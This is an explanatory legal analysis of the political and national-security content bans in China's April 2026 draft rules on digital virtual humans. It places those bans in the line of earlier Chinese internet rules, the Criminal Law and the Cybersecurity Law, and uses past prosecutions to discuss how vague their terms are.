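# National security and political content bans in China's 2026 draft rules on digital humans

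## What the April 2026 draft is and whom it would bind

The Measures for the Administration of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment) are proposed Chinese rules for "digital virtual humans", the computer-generated human figures that sell goods on livestreams, present programmes, answer customers and keep people company online. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content, published the draft on 3 April 2026. Much of it concerns consent, labelling, children and fraud. It would also forbid anyone from using a digital human to spread content that endangers national security, incites subversion of state power, promotes secession or undermines national unity.

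Retailers typically use digital humans in livestreams, in marketing material such as short videos and posters, and for customer service on websites and in apps, according to *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide to the draft for retailers by the lawyer 黄 (Huang). CGTN's *China issues first national standard for virtual digital humans* (2025) reports that digital humans also handle customer service in finance, government services and education. They appeal to businesses because, as the law professor 陈 (Chen, 2026) points out in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, they can work around the clock, cost little to train and can be copied at will.

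Good figures on the size of the industry are scarce. The market researcher 艾媒咨询 (iiMedia Research), in *关于“ai数字人”的报告*, put the core market at 48.06 billion yuan in 2025 (about US$7 billion) and expected it to nearly double by 2030. Its figure of 640 billion yuan includes the business that digital humans bring to related industries. Both are estimates from a firm that sells market reports, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude. The firm also found that the businesses using digital humans are mainly small or very small, which matters because the draft puts duties on users as well as on technology companies.

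### The CAC and the ranks of Chinese rules

The CAC's staff serve both as a government agency and as the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity. The CAC shares responsibility for the internet with other bodies, and in July 2026 it published a draft revision of China's general internet rules that sets out each body's role (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). The CAC coordinates network security and regulates online content across the country. The telecoms authorities oversee market access and network resources, the police handle cybercrime, and the state security organs handle crimes against national security committed online. If a livestream avatar called for secession, the CAC could therefore act against the content, and the police or state security organs could treat it as a crime.

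How much the CAC can do by itself depends on the rank of the rule it writes.

| Rank | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Internet Information Service Measures (2000) |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, often several together | Deep synthesis provisions (2022), on deepfakes and similar technology |
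| Technical standard | Standards bodies | 2025 national standard for customer-service digital humans |

Standards differ somewhat from the other three because many are voluntary and they describe how to build or test a thing more than what the law forbids. A "draft for comment" is a stage, not a rank, and it has no legal force, whatever the rank of the rule it may become.

The digital human draft would become a departmental rule, which ranks two levels below a law, although English-language coverage sometimes calls it a draft law. Departmental rules are the normal form for Chinese AI regulation. 贾 和 龙 (Jia and Long, 2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, noted in January 2026 that China had no statute specifically on AI, so regulators had to rely on general laws. 解, 任 和 周 (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe a series of departmental rules and lower-ranking documents,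 each for one kind of AI service, under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

Under China's Legislation Law, ministries issue departmental rules to carry out laws and State Council regulations or decisions. Without such a basis, a departmental rule cannot reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties. Only a law can create a crime or a prison sentence. A 2021 State Council notice also caps the fines that a ministry may introduce on its own authority at 100,000 yuan in general and 200,000 yuan where the conduct harmed people's life and health or financial security. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) gives the same two amounts as the top fines in the draft.

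The political clauses therefore cannot create new crimes. Inciting subversion and inciting secession are already offences under the Criminal Law, which applies to anyone who commits them through an avatar, whether or not the draft takes effect. A departmental rule can instead specify who must check content, keep logs and act when forbidden content appears.

Chinese regulators sometimes turn to higher-ranking legislation when a departmental rule seems too weak for its subject. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a state television report on the July revision, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, welcomed one such move. He argued that putting blacklists of serious offenders into a State Council regulation would make up for the weakness of existing penalties. Two years after a departmental rule on online abuse took effect, the CAC went further and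 published a draft national law on the subject, as CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* reports. No similar move to a State Council regulation or national law is under way for digital humans.

### What counts as a digital human

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters. A state radio report, 中国之声's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), lists the chapters as general provisions, protection of rights, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. The chapter on service standards contains the list of forbidden activities, and the definitions come at the end of the draft.

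The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that exists in a non-physical world, simulates human appearance, and has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact, or a personality. The definition covers figures made with computer graphics, digital image processing or AI, whether a real person or computation drives them.

Because of the first of those last two "or"s, the definition covers figures made without AI, such as an animated idol that reproduces a motion-capture performer's gestures and speech in real time. Because of the second, the same rules cover a figure whose every word comes from a person and one whose words come from a language model. These cases are rather different for a ban on political speech, because a person is speaking through the first figure, while it's possible that nobody chose the second figure's words.

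The draft covers only digital humans that have a human appearance. A chatbot that only displays text does not qualify, so Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes* is too loose in describing digital humans as AI chatbots. A text-only chatbot may instead come under the separate 2026 rules on AI companions, which cover emotional interaction by AI whether or not it has a body or a face. A companion app with an animated, talking partner would probably come under both sets of rules.

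黄 counts cartoon characters created by brands as a type of digital human, alongside figures modelled on real performers and employees. But the definition leaves open how human a cartoon has to look, so a talking fox in a waistcoat might or might not qualify.

The draft would apply to organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public within China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The phrase "to the public" appears to exclude an avatar that a company uses only to train its own staff. It is less clear whether the draft covers foreign services. The December 2025 draft of the companion rules had a similar phrase about the public in China, and 贾 and 龙 thought its wording could include a provider that serves Chinese users from abroad. If the CAC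 reads the digital human draft the same way, an overseas avatar service with customers in China would have to comply.

### Four roles

Digital humans usually reach their audience through several companies, and the draft divides responsibility among them:

- A **service provider** is an organisation or person that supplies digital human services, for example a website where customers design and run their own avatars.
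- A **technical supporter** supplies the technology behind the service. The developer of the speech model or the animation engine is one.
- A **service user** makes, copies or publishes information with a digital human. A cosmetics brand that runs a livestream with a rented avatar is a service user.
- A **dissemination platform** carries the result to the public, as the video app Douyin and the shopping sites JD and Tmall do.

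CTILS counts only the first three as categories, while 陈 counts all four. The difference is mostly a matter of classification, because platforms have duties under the draft either way. The people watching an avatar are a separate group. They are "users" in everyday English, but not service users in the draft's sense.

A company can hold more than one role, and its role can change even if its avatar stays the same. A brand that uses an avatar to stream on Douyin is normally a service user and can rely to some extent on the platform's existing licences and account controls. If it uses the same avatar to answer customers in its own shopping app, it may become a service provider and have to handle its own registrations.

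Yu Xun, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, defended this spread of responsibility on state radio. Yu said responsibility for complex technology used to fall mostly on a few large platforms and providers. Now the tools are so easy to use that anyone can create and publish a digital human, Yu argued, so the duties of everyone in the chain need to be spelled out. Chen says more bluntly that whoever actually controls the figure is ultimately responsible for it.

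A lawyer in private practice objects in CTILS that the draft names different roles but gives them broadly similar obligations. The lawyer also objects that it makes no allowance for size, so a small platform would need the same kinds of technical and human review as a very large one, which already has them. This complaint seems fair. Both providers and service users would have to monitor risks and keep logs, and if iiMedia is right about who uses digital humans, many of those service users are small shops. The draft does tie the required staff and technology to the scale of the business, which softens the problem, but it doesn't say what a very small business could leave out.

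### The rest of the draft, and the case for it

The draft's political clauses alone give an unrepresentative picture of it. GDN Online's report on its publication led with labels and with services that could mislead children or contribute to addiction. Huang's guide for retailers covers licences, contracts, performers' rights and advertising law. It refers to forbidden content only in general terms and does not mention subversion or secession.

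Much of the draft's chapter on rights concerns consent. Anyone who uses sensitive personal information, such as a face or a voice, to build a digital human would need that person's separate consent, meaning consent given specifically for this use rather than as part of a general contract. The person could later withdraw it. The words "digital human" would have to stay on display next to the figure for as long as it appears. Digital humans could not act as virtual relatives or romantic partners for anyone under 18, or induce minors to overspend or to take up a religion. Nobody could use one to get past face or voice recognition. The CAC also wants the industry to grow, and the draft encourages the use of digital humans "in every field" and promises state support for research.

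Officials justify the draft by how convincing digital humans are. "Digital humans are highly deceptive and realistic," Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, told *China Daily*, as quoted by Biometric Update. Du saw significant risks that people would use them to generate harmful content, spread rumours, incite crime or push consumers into buying. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) lists the CAC's stated aims as healthy and standardised development of the industry, protection of the public interest and order online.

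Du's argument works well for some parts of the draft. A permanent label helps viewers who can't tell a digital human from a person, and a consent rule protects people whose faces anyone could copy. The argument works much less well for the political clauses, which would apply just as fully to an obvious, labeled cartoon that deceives nobody. Those clauses must instead come from the long-standing Chinese view that the content they ban is unacceptable in any medium.

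### Where the draft stands

In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan (段), Wang (王) and colleagues (2026) group the draft with three other measures from the same few weeks: ethics-review rules for AI (2 April), the companion rules (10 April), and a system of standards for humanoid robots. They see the draft as filling the gap between software that talks like a person and machines that move like one.

The CAC took comments on the draft until 6 May 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the draft's status from that day as "processing consultation". On 5 August, 陈 called on regulators to put it into effect as soon as possible and to work out the detailed responsibilities and penalties. There is no sign of a final version since then, but a release during the autumn is possible, so readers who need the exact wording may want to check for one.

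The companion rules give some idea of the usual pace. The CAC published them in draft on 27 December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), and the final text followed about fifteen weeks later. It took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭 [Guo], 2026). The digital human draft had already been pending for more than fifteen weeks when 陈 wrote. That alone doesn't suggest trouble, since some Chinese drafts take far longer. The revision of the general internet rules, for example, went out for a second round of comments in July.

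The draft digital human rules bind none of the four groups until they have an order and a starting date, although older laws and rules on the same content already do. The deep synthesis provisions, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), have both. They open with an order number, the date of the CAC meeting that approved the text, the signatures of the heads of the CAC and two ministries, and a starting date about six weeks after publication.

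## The draft's ban on political content, clause by clause

Most of the content that the draft bans digital humans from spreading is already illegal for anyone to spread by any means. The rules on content are in Articles 11, 12 and 18, which Huang cites as a group. Article 11 probably lists the banned content, Article 12 sets the weaker duty to "prevent and resist" certain other content, and Article 18 sets the duties of dissemination platforms, judging by the order in which Digital Policy Alert lists the three subjects.

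### The whole list

English reports each give part of the list, so the table combines the items in Digital Policy Alert, Biometric Update and Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026). The Chinese phrases are the standard ones in Chinese legislation, and the English wording of the political clauses follows them closely.

| Banned content | Standard Chinese phrase | Where national law defines it |
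|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security | 危害国家安全 | National Security Law, Article 2 |
| Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system | 煽动颠覆国家政权、推翻社会主义制度 | Criminal Law, Article 105 (the offence) |
| Promoting secession or undermining national unity | 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一 | Criminal Law, Article 103 (the offence) |
| Advocating terrorism or extremism | 宣扬恐怖主义、极端主义 | Counter-Terrorism Law, Articles 3 and 4 |
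| "Historical nihilism" | 历史虚无主义 | Nowhere |
| Violating core socialist values | 违背社会主义核心价值观 | Nowhere, though the values themselves are an official list |
| Obscenity, pornography, gambling and violence | 淫秽、色情、赌博、暴力 | Criminal Law, Article 367 (obscenity only) |
| Rumours | 谣言 | No general definition |
| Insult, defamation and other harm to people's rights | 侮辱、诽谤 | Criminal Law, Article 246 (the offences) |

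The draft also bans conduct that has little to do with speech. In 中国之声's report, Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the example of registering accounts that break the rules. The penalties in Article 24, as CTILS describes them, don't single out political content. A call for secession would normally fall in the lower of the two bands of fines, and any heavier punishment would have to come from other laws.

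The ban covers generating forbidden content as well as disseminating it. The two happen at once when a person voices an avatar live, but when a language model drives the avatar, a filter may delete a sentence after the model writes it and before anyone hears it. On a literal reading of the ban, the provider has still used a digital human to generate forbidden content. The CAC seems unlikely to fine a company for content its filter blocked, but the wording gives regulators a reason to examine what a model produces in testing as well as what it broadcasts.

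### National security, honour and interests

Chinese legislation often uses the phrase 危害国家安全、荣誉和利益 (endangering the country's security, honour and interests). It echoes Article 54 of the Constitution, which obliges citizens to safeguard all three. Biometric Update and Digital Policy Alert mention only security in their summaries of the draft. The difference has little practical effect, because the Cybersecurity Law also protects honour and interests, and it applies to avatars as to everything else online.

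Security is the only one of the three with a general legal definition. Article 2 of the National Security Law (2015) defines it as relative freedom from danger and from internal and external threats, together with the ability to maintain that freedom. The definition covers the state's political power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity; the people's welfare; sustainable economic and social development; and the state's "other major interests".

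The first and last entries matter most for speech. "Political power" (政权) means, roughly, who rules. Article 1 of the Constitution makes the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a challenge to the Party's rule counts in practice as a threat to national security. "Other major interests" makes the definition open-ended. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, criticised the law as too broad and too vague within a week of its adoption.

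The journalist Shi Tao's case shows how courts have applied the idea to information. In 2004, Shi emailed a website in New York his notes on an official directive restricting how the Chinese press could cover the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. In 2005, a court in Changsha sentenced him to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad, an offence in the Criminal Law's chapter on endangering national security.

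"Honour" has no general definition, but separate laws protect its symbols, including the flag, the national anthem and the reputation of heroes and martyrs. In 2018, Shanghai police detained Yang Kaili, a popular livestreamer on the platform Huya, for five days for insulting the anthem. She had sung its opening during a broadcast while waving her arms like a conductor. A shop would take a similar risk if its avatar performed the same routine, which an animator could easily create by accident.

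"Interests" is the loosest of the three, since almost any policy serves some national interest. It adds little when a more specific clause applies, but could otherwise cover nearly anything.

### Subversion of state power and the socialist system

The second clause bans inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system (煽动颠覆国家政权、推翻社会主义制度). Biometric Update mistranslates 国家政权 (state power) as "state sovereignty". Sovereignty (主权) is a country's independence from other countries, while 政权 concerns who governs it, so the clause protects the government from its own citizens at least as much as it protects China from foreigners.

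Article 105 of the Criminal Law contains two offences. The first is organising, plotting or carrying out subversion, for which ringleaders face ten years to life. The second is inciting subversion "by spreading rumours, slander or other means", which carries up to five years, or more than five for ringleaders and serious cases. The draft's clause matches the incitement offence. Neither the article nor its usual interpretation requires a call for violence or any likelihood that the audience will act.

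The best-known conviction is of the writer Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize. In December 2009 the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court sentenced him to eleven years for inciting subversion. Its judgment relied on Charter 08, a manifesto he helped write, and on six essays he had published online. The passages the court quoted included calls to end one-party rule and establish a federal republic, but none of the passages urged force.

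The court also treated the medium as part of the offence, noting that the internet spreads information fast and far. It cited how widely others had linked to and reposted the essays as a reason to treat the case as serious. By that reasoning, a person who programmed an avatar to repeat a forbidden message around the clock on many channels would have committed a more serious offence.

A crime of incitement requires intent, which is a real limit when a language model produces the words and nobody wanted them. An administrative penalty is easier to impose. Under Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, a party avoids punishment if it can prove that it was not at fault, unless another law or a State Council regulation provides otherwise. A business whose avatar blurted out something subversive would therefore have to show that it had taken proper care. (Which business that is depends on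 the draft's duties for each role.)

The clause is less clear about speech that stops short of openly calling for a change of system. Complaints about local officials or housing prices are common on Chinese platforms and rarely lead to subversion charges. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They found that censors often left harsh criticism of the state alone, and were much more likely to delete posts that might bring people together for collective action, even when the posts supported the government. The study is old and controls have tightened since, but it suggests that the wording of the law was a poor guide to what censors removed.

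### Secession and undermining unity

The third clause is 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一. Literally, it forbids inciting people to split the country or undermine the unity of the state. Article 103 of the Criminal Law punishes both the act and incitement to it. The prison terms for incitement are the same as in Article 105.

Taiwan is the only subject on which officials have explained in some detail what inciting secession means. In June 2024 the Supreme People's Court and four other bodies issued guidelines on punishing "diehard" supporters of Taiwanese independence. They define incitement to include stubbornly advocating or spreading the case for independence, or programmes and plans to achieve it. They also treat promoting Taiwan's entry into international organisations reserved for sovereign states as a form of secession itself. The ban would clearly cover an avatar scripted to campaign for Taiwanese membership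 of the United Nations.

Other regions have no comparable guidance, and courts have punished speech that fell far short of an open call for independence. Tashi Wangchuk, a Tibetan shopkeeper, appeared in a 2015 *New York Times* video about his attempt to sue local officials over the lack of Tibetan-language education. He told the newspaper that he did not advocate independence, but a court in Qinghai province sentenced him to five years in 2018 for inciting separatism. The video was the main evidence at the trial.

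Regulators can also act when no crime has been committed. In January 2018 the hotel company Marriott sent Chinese customers a questionnaire that listed Tibet, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as separate countries. Shanghai's internet regulator ordered Marriott to close its Chinese website and app for a week, although nobody at the company had urged anyone to secede. For most businesses with a digital human, this is a much more realistic danger than prosecution. For example, a customer might ask the avatar which countries the brand ships to, and the avatar might include Taiwan in its list.

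### Which kind of unity?

"National unity" can translate two Chinese terms. 国家统一 is the unity of the state, meaning that its territory remains one country. 民族团结 is solidarity among China's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups. Older translations often rendered the second term as "national unity" too, because 民族 can mean either "nation" or "ethnic group". Article 52 of the Constitution lists the two separately in one sentence and requires citizens to safeguard both.

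In the draft, "national unity" almost certainly means territorial unity. The Reuters report, which Tuoi Tre News also carried as *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026), lists undermining national unity directly after promoting secession. Article 103 and the Cybersecurity Law also pair the two, and both use the term 国家统一. When Chinese rules mention ethnic solidarity, they usually place it beside ethnic hatred and discrimination instead.

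It is less certain whether the draft has a separate clause on ethnic unity, since none of the three English reports lists one among the bans. Digital Policy Alert lists incitement to discrimination, but in the weaker tier of content that providers and users must prevent, where it may well refer to prejudice between regions or social groups.

A gap in the draft would not make such speech legal. Article 15 of the State Council's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000) bans content that undermines the unity of the state in one item, and content that incites ethnic hatred or undermines ethnic unity in another. Those Measures outrank the draft and would still apply alongside it. Inciting ethnic hatred is also a crime under Article 249 of the Criminal Law when the circumstances are serious.

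The distinction between state unity and ethnic unity still matters for deciding which ban a remark violates. "Tibet should be independent" concerns the unity of the state. An avatar that mocked Tibetans as backward would violate ethnic unity without questioning the country's borders. Tashi Wangchuk's case blurred the two, because his complaint about the treatment of a minority language led to a conviction for separatism.

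### Neighbouring items with political uses

Several other items on the list are less obviously political, and they can cover speech that would be hard to describe as subversion or secession.

**Terrorism and extremism.** Article 3 of the Counter-Terrorism Law defines terrorism as "propositions and actions" that use violence, sabotage or intimidation for political or ideological ends, so the definition covers ideas as well as acts. Extremism, in Article 4, includes inciting hatred or discrimination, or advocating violence, by distorting religious teachings "or by other methods". Many countries ban the promotion of terrorism, but China's ban is unusually political because of the local legislation built on it. Xinjiang's 2017 regulation on "de-extremification" counts "abnormal" beards and refusing state radio and television among the signs of extremism. A digital human that recommended either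 as a religious practice could violate this item, even though the speech would be peaceful.

Biometric Update explains **historical nihilism** as the Party's term for views that go against the official version of history. The term has no statutory definition. In April 2021 the CAC's reporting centre opened a channel for the public to report online examples, which it described as distorting the history of the Party, attacking its leadership and slandering heroes. A related offence, insulting or slandering heroes and martyrs, had entered the Criminal Law the month before.

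Qiu Ziming, a blogger with more than two million followers, was among the first people convicted of defaming heroes and martyrs. He had questioned the official death toll from a 2020 border clash with India and suggested that the commander survived because of his rank. A Nanjing court sentenced him to eight months in May 2021. This item clearly matters for museum guides and teaching avatars, which businesses sell to talk about the past.

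Digital Policy Alert reports that the digital human draft bans content that violates the twelve **core socialist values**, which are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The Party adopted the list in 2012, and it entered the Constitution in 2018. The ban goes further than officials' normal use of the list, which is to promote the values. The July 2026 revision of the general internet rules follows that normal use by making the values a guide for all internet services.

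That is a strange basis for a prohibition, because someone who calls for competitive elections appears to favour democracy, the second value on the list. The item's scope therefore depends on what the Party means by democracy, which the twelve words don't define.

**Rumours.** In ordinary English, a rumour is unconfirmed and may be true. Chinese criminal law is fairly narrow. Article 291-1 punishes people who knowingly spread false reports of disasters, epidemics, dangers or police alerts if the reports seriously disturb public order. Police have applied the idea more loosely. In December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a SARS-like illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. Police reprimanded him days later for making untrue statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020 after a national investigation, but Li had already died of the disease.

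### The content to "prevent and resist"

The draft places a tier of undesirable content below the banned list. Huang lists sexual suggestion and provocation, gore and violence, and incitement to discrimination, which providers and users must take measures to "prevent and resist" (防范和抵制). Digital Policy Alert adds horror and cruelty. None of the reported items is political in the way that secession is.

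An avatar must not produce or spread banned content, whatever effort the provider made to prevent it. For content in the other tier, the provider only has to take measures, so one that ran sensible filters can argue that it complied even if something got through. In principle, a provider therefore has more room for error with a bloody horror scene than with a remark about Taiwan.

The line between the two tiers may be less firm in practice. Violence is on the banned list and gore is in the lower tier, with no obvious way to tell them apart. Huang also tells retailers that digital humans may not generate or spread "illegal and undesirable" information, which treats both tiers as banned, before turning to the duty to prevent. That may be a cautious lawyer's shorthand, but it is also sensible advice for retailers that want to avoid disputes with a regulator over how suggestive an avatar was.

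The July revision of the general internet rules has the same two tiers, according to a summary by the business news outlet Yicai, but it would bar operators of influential public accounts from publishing any undesirable content. If that provision survives, the softer tier would no longer apply to a virtual idol with a large following, though it would still apply to a small shop's avatar.

### Are the terms too vague?

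A common objection to lists of this kind is that they don't tell speakers what is forbidden. Human Rights Watch makes this objection to the 2026 bill for a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law. The bill would be a national law that puts the police in the lead. It would cover Chinese citizens abroad, as well as foreign organisations that serve users in China, if their violations harm national security or public interests. The digital human draft has a narrower subject and much smaller penalties, so not all of the criticism applies to it. The objection to the wording does apply, because both texts rely on the same undefined ideas of national security and public interest.

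The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 (2011), on freedom of expression, sets out a widely used test. A restriction on speech must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must not give officials unlimited discretion. China signed the underlying treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the test does not bind Chinese regulators, but it is still a fair way to judge whether a rule can serve its purpose.

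Official and scholarly defenders of the draft have not answered the objection directly, but they describe the draft as clear. The state radio report stresses that the draft lists forbidden activities, and Liu calls its coverage fairly comprehensive. The law professor Chen argues that it takes principles from the Cybersecurity Law, the personal information law and the generative AI rules and makes them concrete for digital humans. Du Cuilan of the national computer emergency response centre writes in an article on the news site Huanqiu that the draft sets a minimum standard for safety, clarifies each party's responsibilities, and helps protect national security and social stability.

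Much of this is right about the draft as a whole. The draft requires the words "digital human" to stay on the screen and bans using an avatar to fool a face scanner, and both rules are very concrete. Du's examples of danger are avatars that diagnose patients or recommend shares, and a business can easily tell whether its avatar does those things.

The political clauses list dangerous subjects but don't specify where criticism becomes incitement, and a longer list wouldn't either. They repeat a formula that isn't specific to digital humans and could appear unchanged in a rule about newspapers. Lawyers seem to agree. Duan, Wang and colleagues call the equivalent ban in the companion rules "generic" and move straight on to the new parts. Chen's call for more detailed rules is consistent with this reading.

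The formula also appears outside the CAC's rules. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a proposal by Chinese scholars for a general AI law, translated by DigiChina, would ban content that incites subversion, calls for the overthrow of the socialist system or endangers national security and interests. This suggests that Chinese drafters treat the wording as standard and take its meaning from elsewhere.

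Defenders of the draft could argue that its clauses on subversion and secession correspond to criminal offences that have been prosecuted for decades, and that anyone who works in Chinese media knows roughly which subjects to avoid. They could add that no legislature can list every forbidden sentence in advance, that laws everywhere contain some broad terms, and that a business can avoid trouble by keeping its avatar to commercial subjects such as face cream.

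This defence has some force in the clear cases under each clause. A company that scripted its avatar to demand independence for Taiwan could not plausibly claim to be surprised. The defence is much weaker in borderline cases, where the past cases themselves have changed what counts as a violation. Tashi Wangchuk had good reason to think that asking for language classes was legal, since Article 4 of the Constitution gives ethnic groups the freedom to use and develop their languages. Past cases are also a limited guide because Chinese courts do not treat ordinary judgments as binding precedent and publish few of those that concern state security. National honour, historical nihilism and violations of core socialist values do not even have a general definition.

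Broad terms do less damage where a court can narrow them. Under Article 53 of the Administrative Litigation Law, someone who challenges an official decision can ask the court to review the lower-ranking document behind it, but the article excludes departmental rules, and the draft would become one. A shop fined over its avatar's remarks could argue in court that the CAC had misapplied the clause, but could not ask the court to review the clause itself for vagueness. It is cheaper for most operators to block the whole subject, including the large part of it that is legal.

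## The general internet rules from which the list comes

The draft's political clauses repeat wording that Chinese authorities have used in general internet rules since the 1990s. Those rules apply to anything published online, including what an avatar says. Two versions of the list are in use, one from a State Council regulation of 2000 and the other from the Criminal Law. The draft mostly follows the Criminal Law version.

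### The 2000 Measures

The State Council's Internet Information Service Management Measures took effect in September 2000, when roughly 20 million people in China were online. They are still in force, with minor amendments. Article 15 forbids providers of internet information services to produce, copy, publish or spread nine kinds of content:

1. Opposition to the basic principles of the Constitution
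2. Content that endangers national security, gives away state secrets, subverts state power or undermines national unity
3. Harm to the country's honour and interests
4. Incitement to ethnic hatred or discrimination, and damage to ethnic unity
5. Attacks on state religious policy, and the promotion of cults or "feudal superstition"
6. Rumours, and content that disturbs social order or stability
7. Obscenity, gambling, violence, murder, terror and encouragement to crime
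8. Insults, defamation and other violations of people's rights
9. Anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit

The ninth category doesn't cover bans found only in departmental rules, which are neither laws nor administrative regulations. The CAC therefore can't extend the list just by writing a new ban into such rules. This limit matters for the few parts of the draft that have no counterpart in higher-ranking legislation.

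Article 16 requires a provider that discovers forbidden content to stop transmitting it immediately, keep the relevant records and report it to the authorities. The duty applies only to content that "clearly" belongs to one of the nine categories. For example, a shop that found a customer's post calling for Tibetan independence on its message board in 2001 had to take the post down, save a copy and report it, but Article 16 did not require the shop to look for such posts.

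That duty was plainly written for other people's posts. When a brand runs an avatar in its own shopping app, the avatar's remarks are the brand's own material, so they fall under the outright ban in Article 15, which doesn't mention intent.

The Measures set no fine of their own for banned content. Article 20 leaves crimes to the criminal law, and lesser violations to the police or state security organs under other legislation. The authorities can also suspend a commercial provider's business, cancel its licence or shut down a non-commercial site. For an online shop, any of these would probably cost more than 100,000 yuan, the draft's top fine in ordinary cases.

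Article 15 applies only to providers of internet information services, and a cosmetics brand that streams on Douyin with a rented avatar isn't obviously one. Article 20 covers anyone who produces or spreads the content. It also refers the police to an older set of rules whose ban applies to everyone.

### The Criminal Law's version

In December 1997, with the State Council's approval, the Ministry of Public Security issued those older rules on the security of computer networks connected to the internet. Article 5 bars any organisation or individual from making, copying, looking up or spreading several kinds of content online, including content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system, split the country or undermine its unity.

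This wording is essentially the same as the draft's, but 28 years older. It came from the Criminal Law, which the National People's Congress had revised in March 1997, replacing "counter-revolutionary" crimes with crimes of endangering national security. In December 2000, the Congress's Standing Committee used the same phrases in a decision confirming that people who incite subversion or secession online can face prosecution.

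The 1997 list also banned content that damaged the reputation of state organs, which would cover many ordinary complaints about officials. None of the later general lists includes this ban.

The 1997 rules require incitement, while the 2000 Measures forbid content "subverting" state power and don't mention incitement. A museum accused under the 1997 rules could argue that its avatar had described a separatist movement without encouraging anyone to join it. Under the 2000 Measures, it would have to argue that the description did not undermine national unity, which is a vaguer question. Both sets of rules are in force, so an official can use whichever is more convenient.

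### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, put the Criminal Law's phrases into China's main national law on the internet. Article 12 of the 2016 text forbids any individual or organisation to use networks to endanger national security, honour and interests. It also bans inciting subversion, the overthrow of the socialist system or secession; undermining national unity; promoting terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred; spreading obscenity or disruptive false information; and violating other people's rights.

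Article 12 bans activities rather than content, but the difference has little effect because the law's penalty provisions treat information that violates the article as banned from publication or transmission.

In an article on the news site Huanqiu about the Cybersecurity Law's recent amendment, Fang Yu (方禹) describes the law as the most basic one on online content and the main legal basis for lower-ranking content rules. The CAC's rules support this description. According to 贾 and 龙, the December 2025 draft of the companion rules cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 Measures and six other laws and regulations as its basis. The deep synthesis provisions also cite the Cybersecurity Law and the 2000 Measures, and the generative AI measures cite the Cybersecurity Law and repeat much of its political wording.

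The law also broadened the duty to act on forbidden content. Article 47 of the 2016 text requires network operators to manage what their users publish. Operators that discover prohibited information must stop transmitting it, remove it, keep it from spreading, save records and report it. The word "clearly" is gone, so an operator can no longer defend itself by saying a post was borderline. Fang sums up the system as a sequence in which users must not publish prohibited information, platforms watch for it in real time and regulators enforce the rules.

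The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The CAC had proposed a first set of changes in September 2022, and a new draft followed in March 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The amendment inserted a new Article 3 on the Communist Party's leadership of cybersecurity work, which moved the general ban from Article 12 to Article 13 without changing its wording. Commentary that cites the ban as Article 12 is therefore outdated only in the article number.

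A second new article, Article 20, deals with AI. The law firm Haynes Boone calls it a framework provision in *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cyber Security Law in Effect*. According to the text quoted in Jin Xin's (金歆) report on the amendment, it commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not list forbidden content, so an avatar's political remarks still come under the same general ban as a human streamer's.

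The change in liability probably matters more for avatar businesses. Fang writes that the amendment made platforms more responsible for monitoring content and cooperating with regulators, and advises livestreaming companies, video platforms and influencer agencies to review their content risks thoroughly.

### The two tiers of 2020

The CAC's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem took effect in March 2020. They are a departmental rule, as the draft would also be if adopted. They cover platforms, users and "content producers", meaning anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online. The cosmetics brand with a rented avatar is clearly a content producer, even if it is not a provider under the 2000 Measures.

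Article 6 of the 2020 provisions lists eleven kinds of illegal content. The first three repeat the opening of the 2000 list word for word, although the Cybersecurity Law was already in force, so they ban "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity" but the provisions don't mention incitement, secession or the socialist system. The provisions add terrorism and extremism, and a separate item on insulting heroes and martyrs or distorting their deeds.

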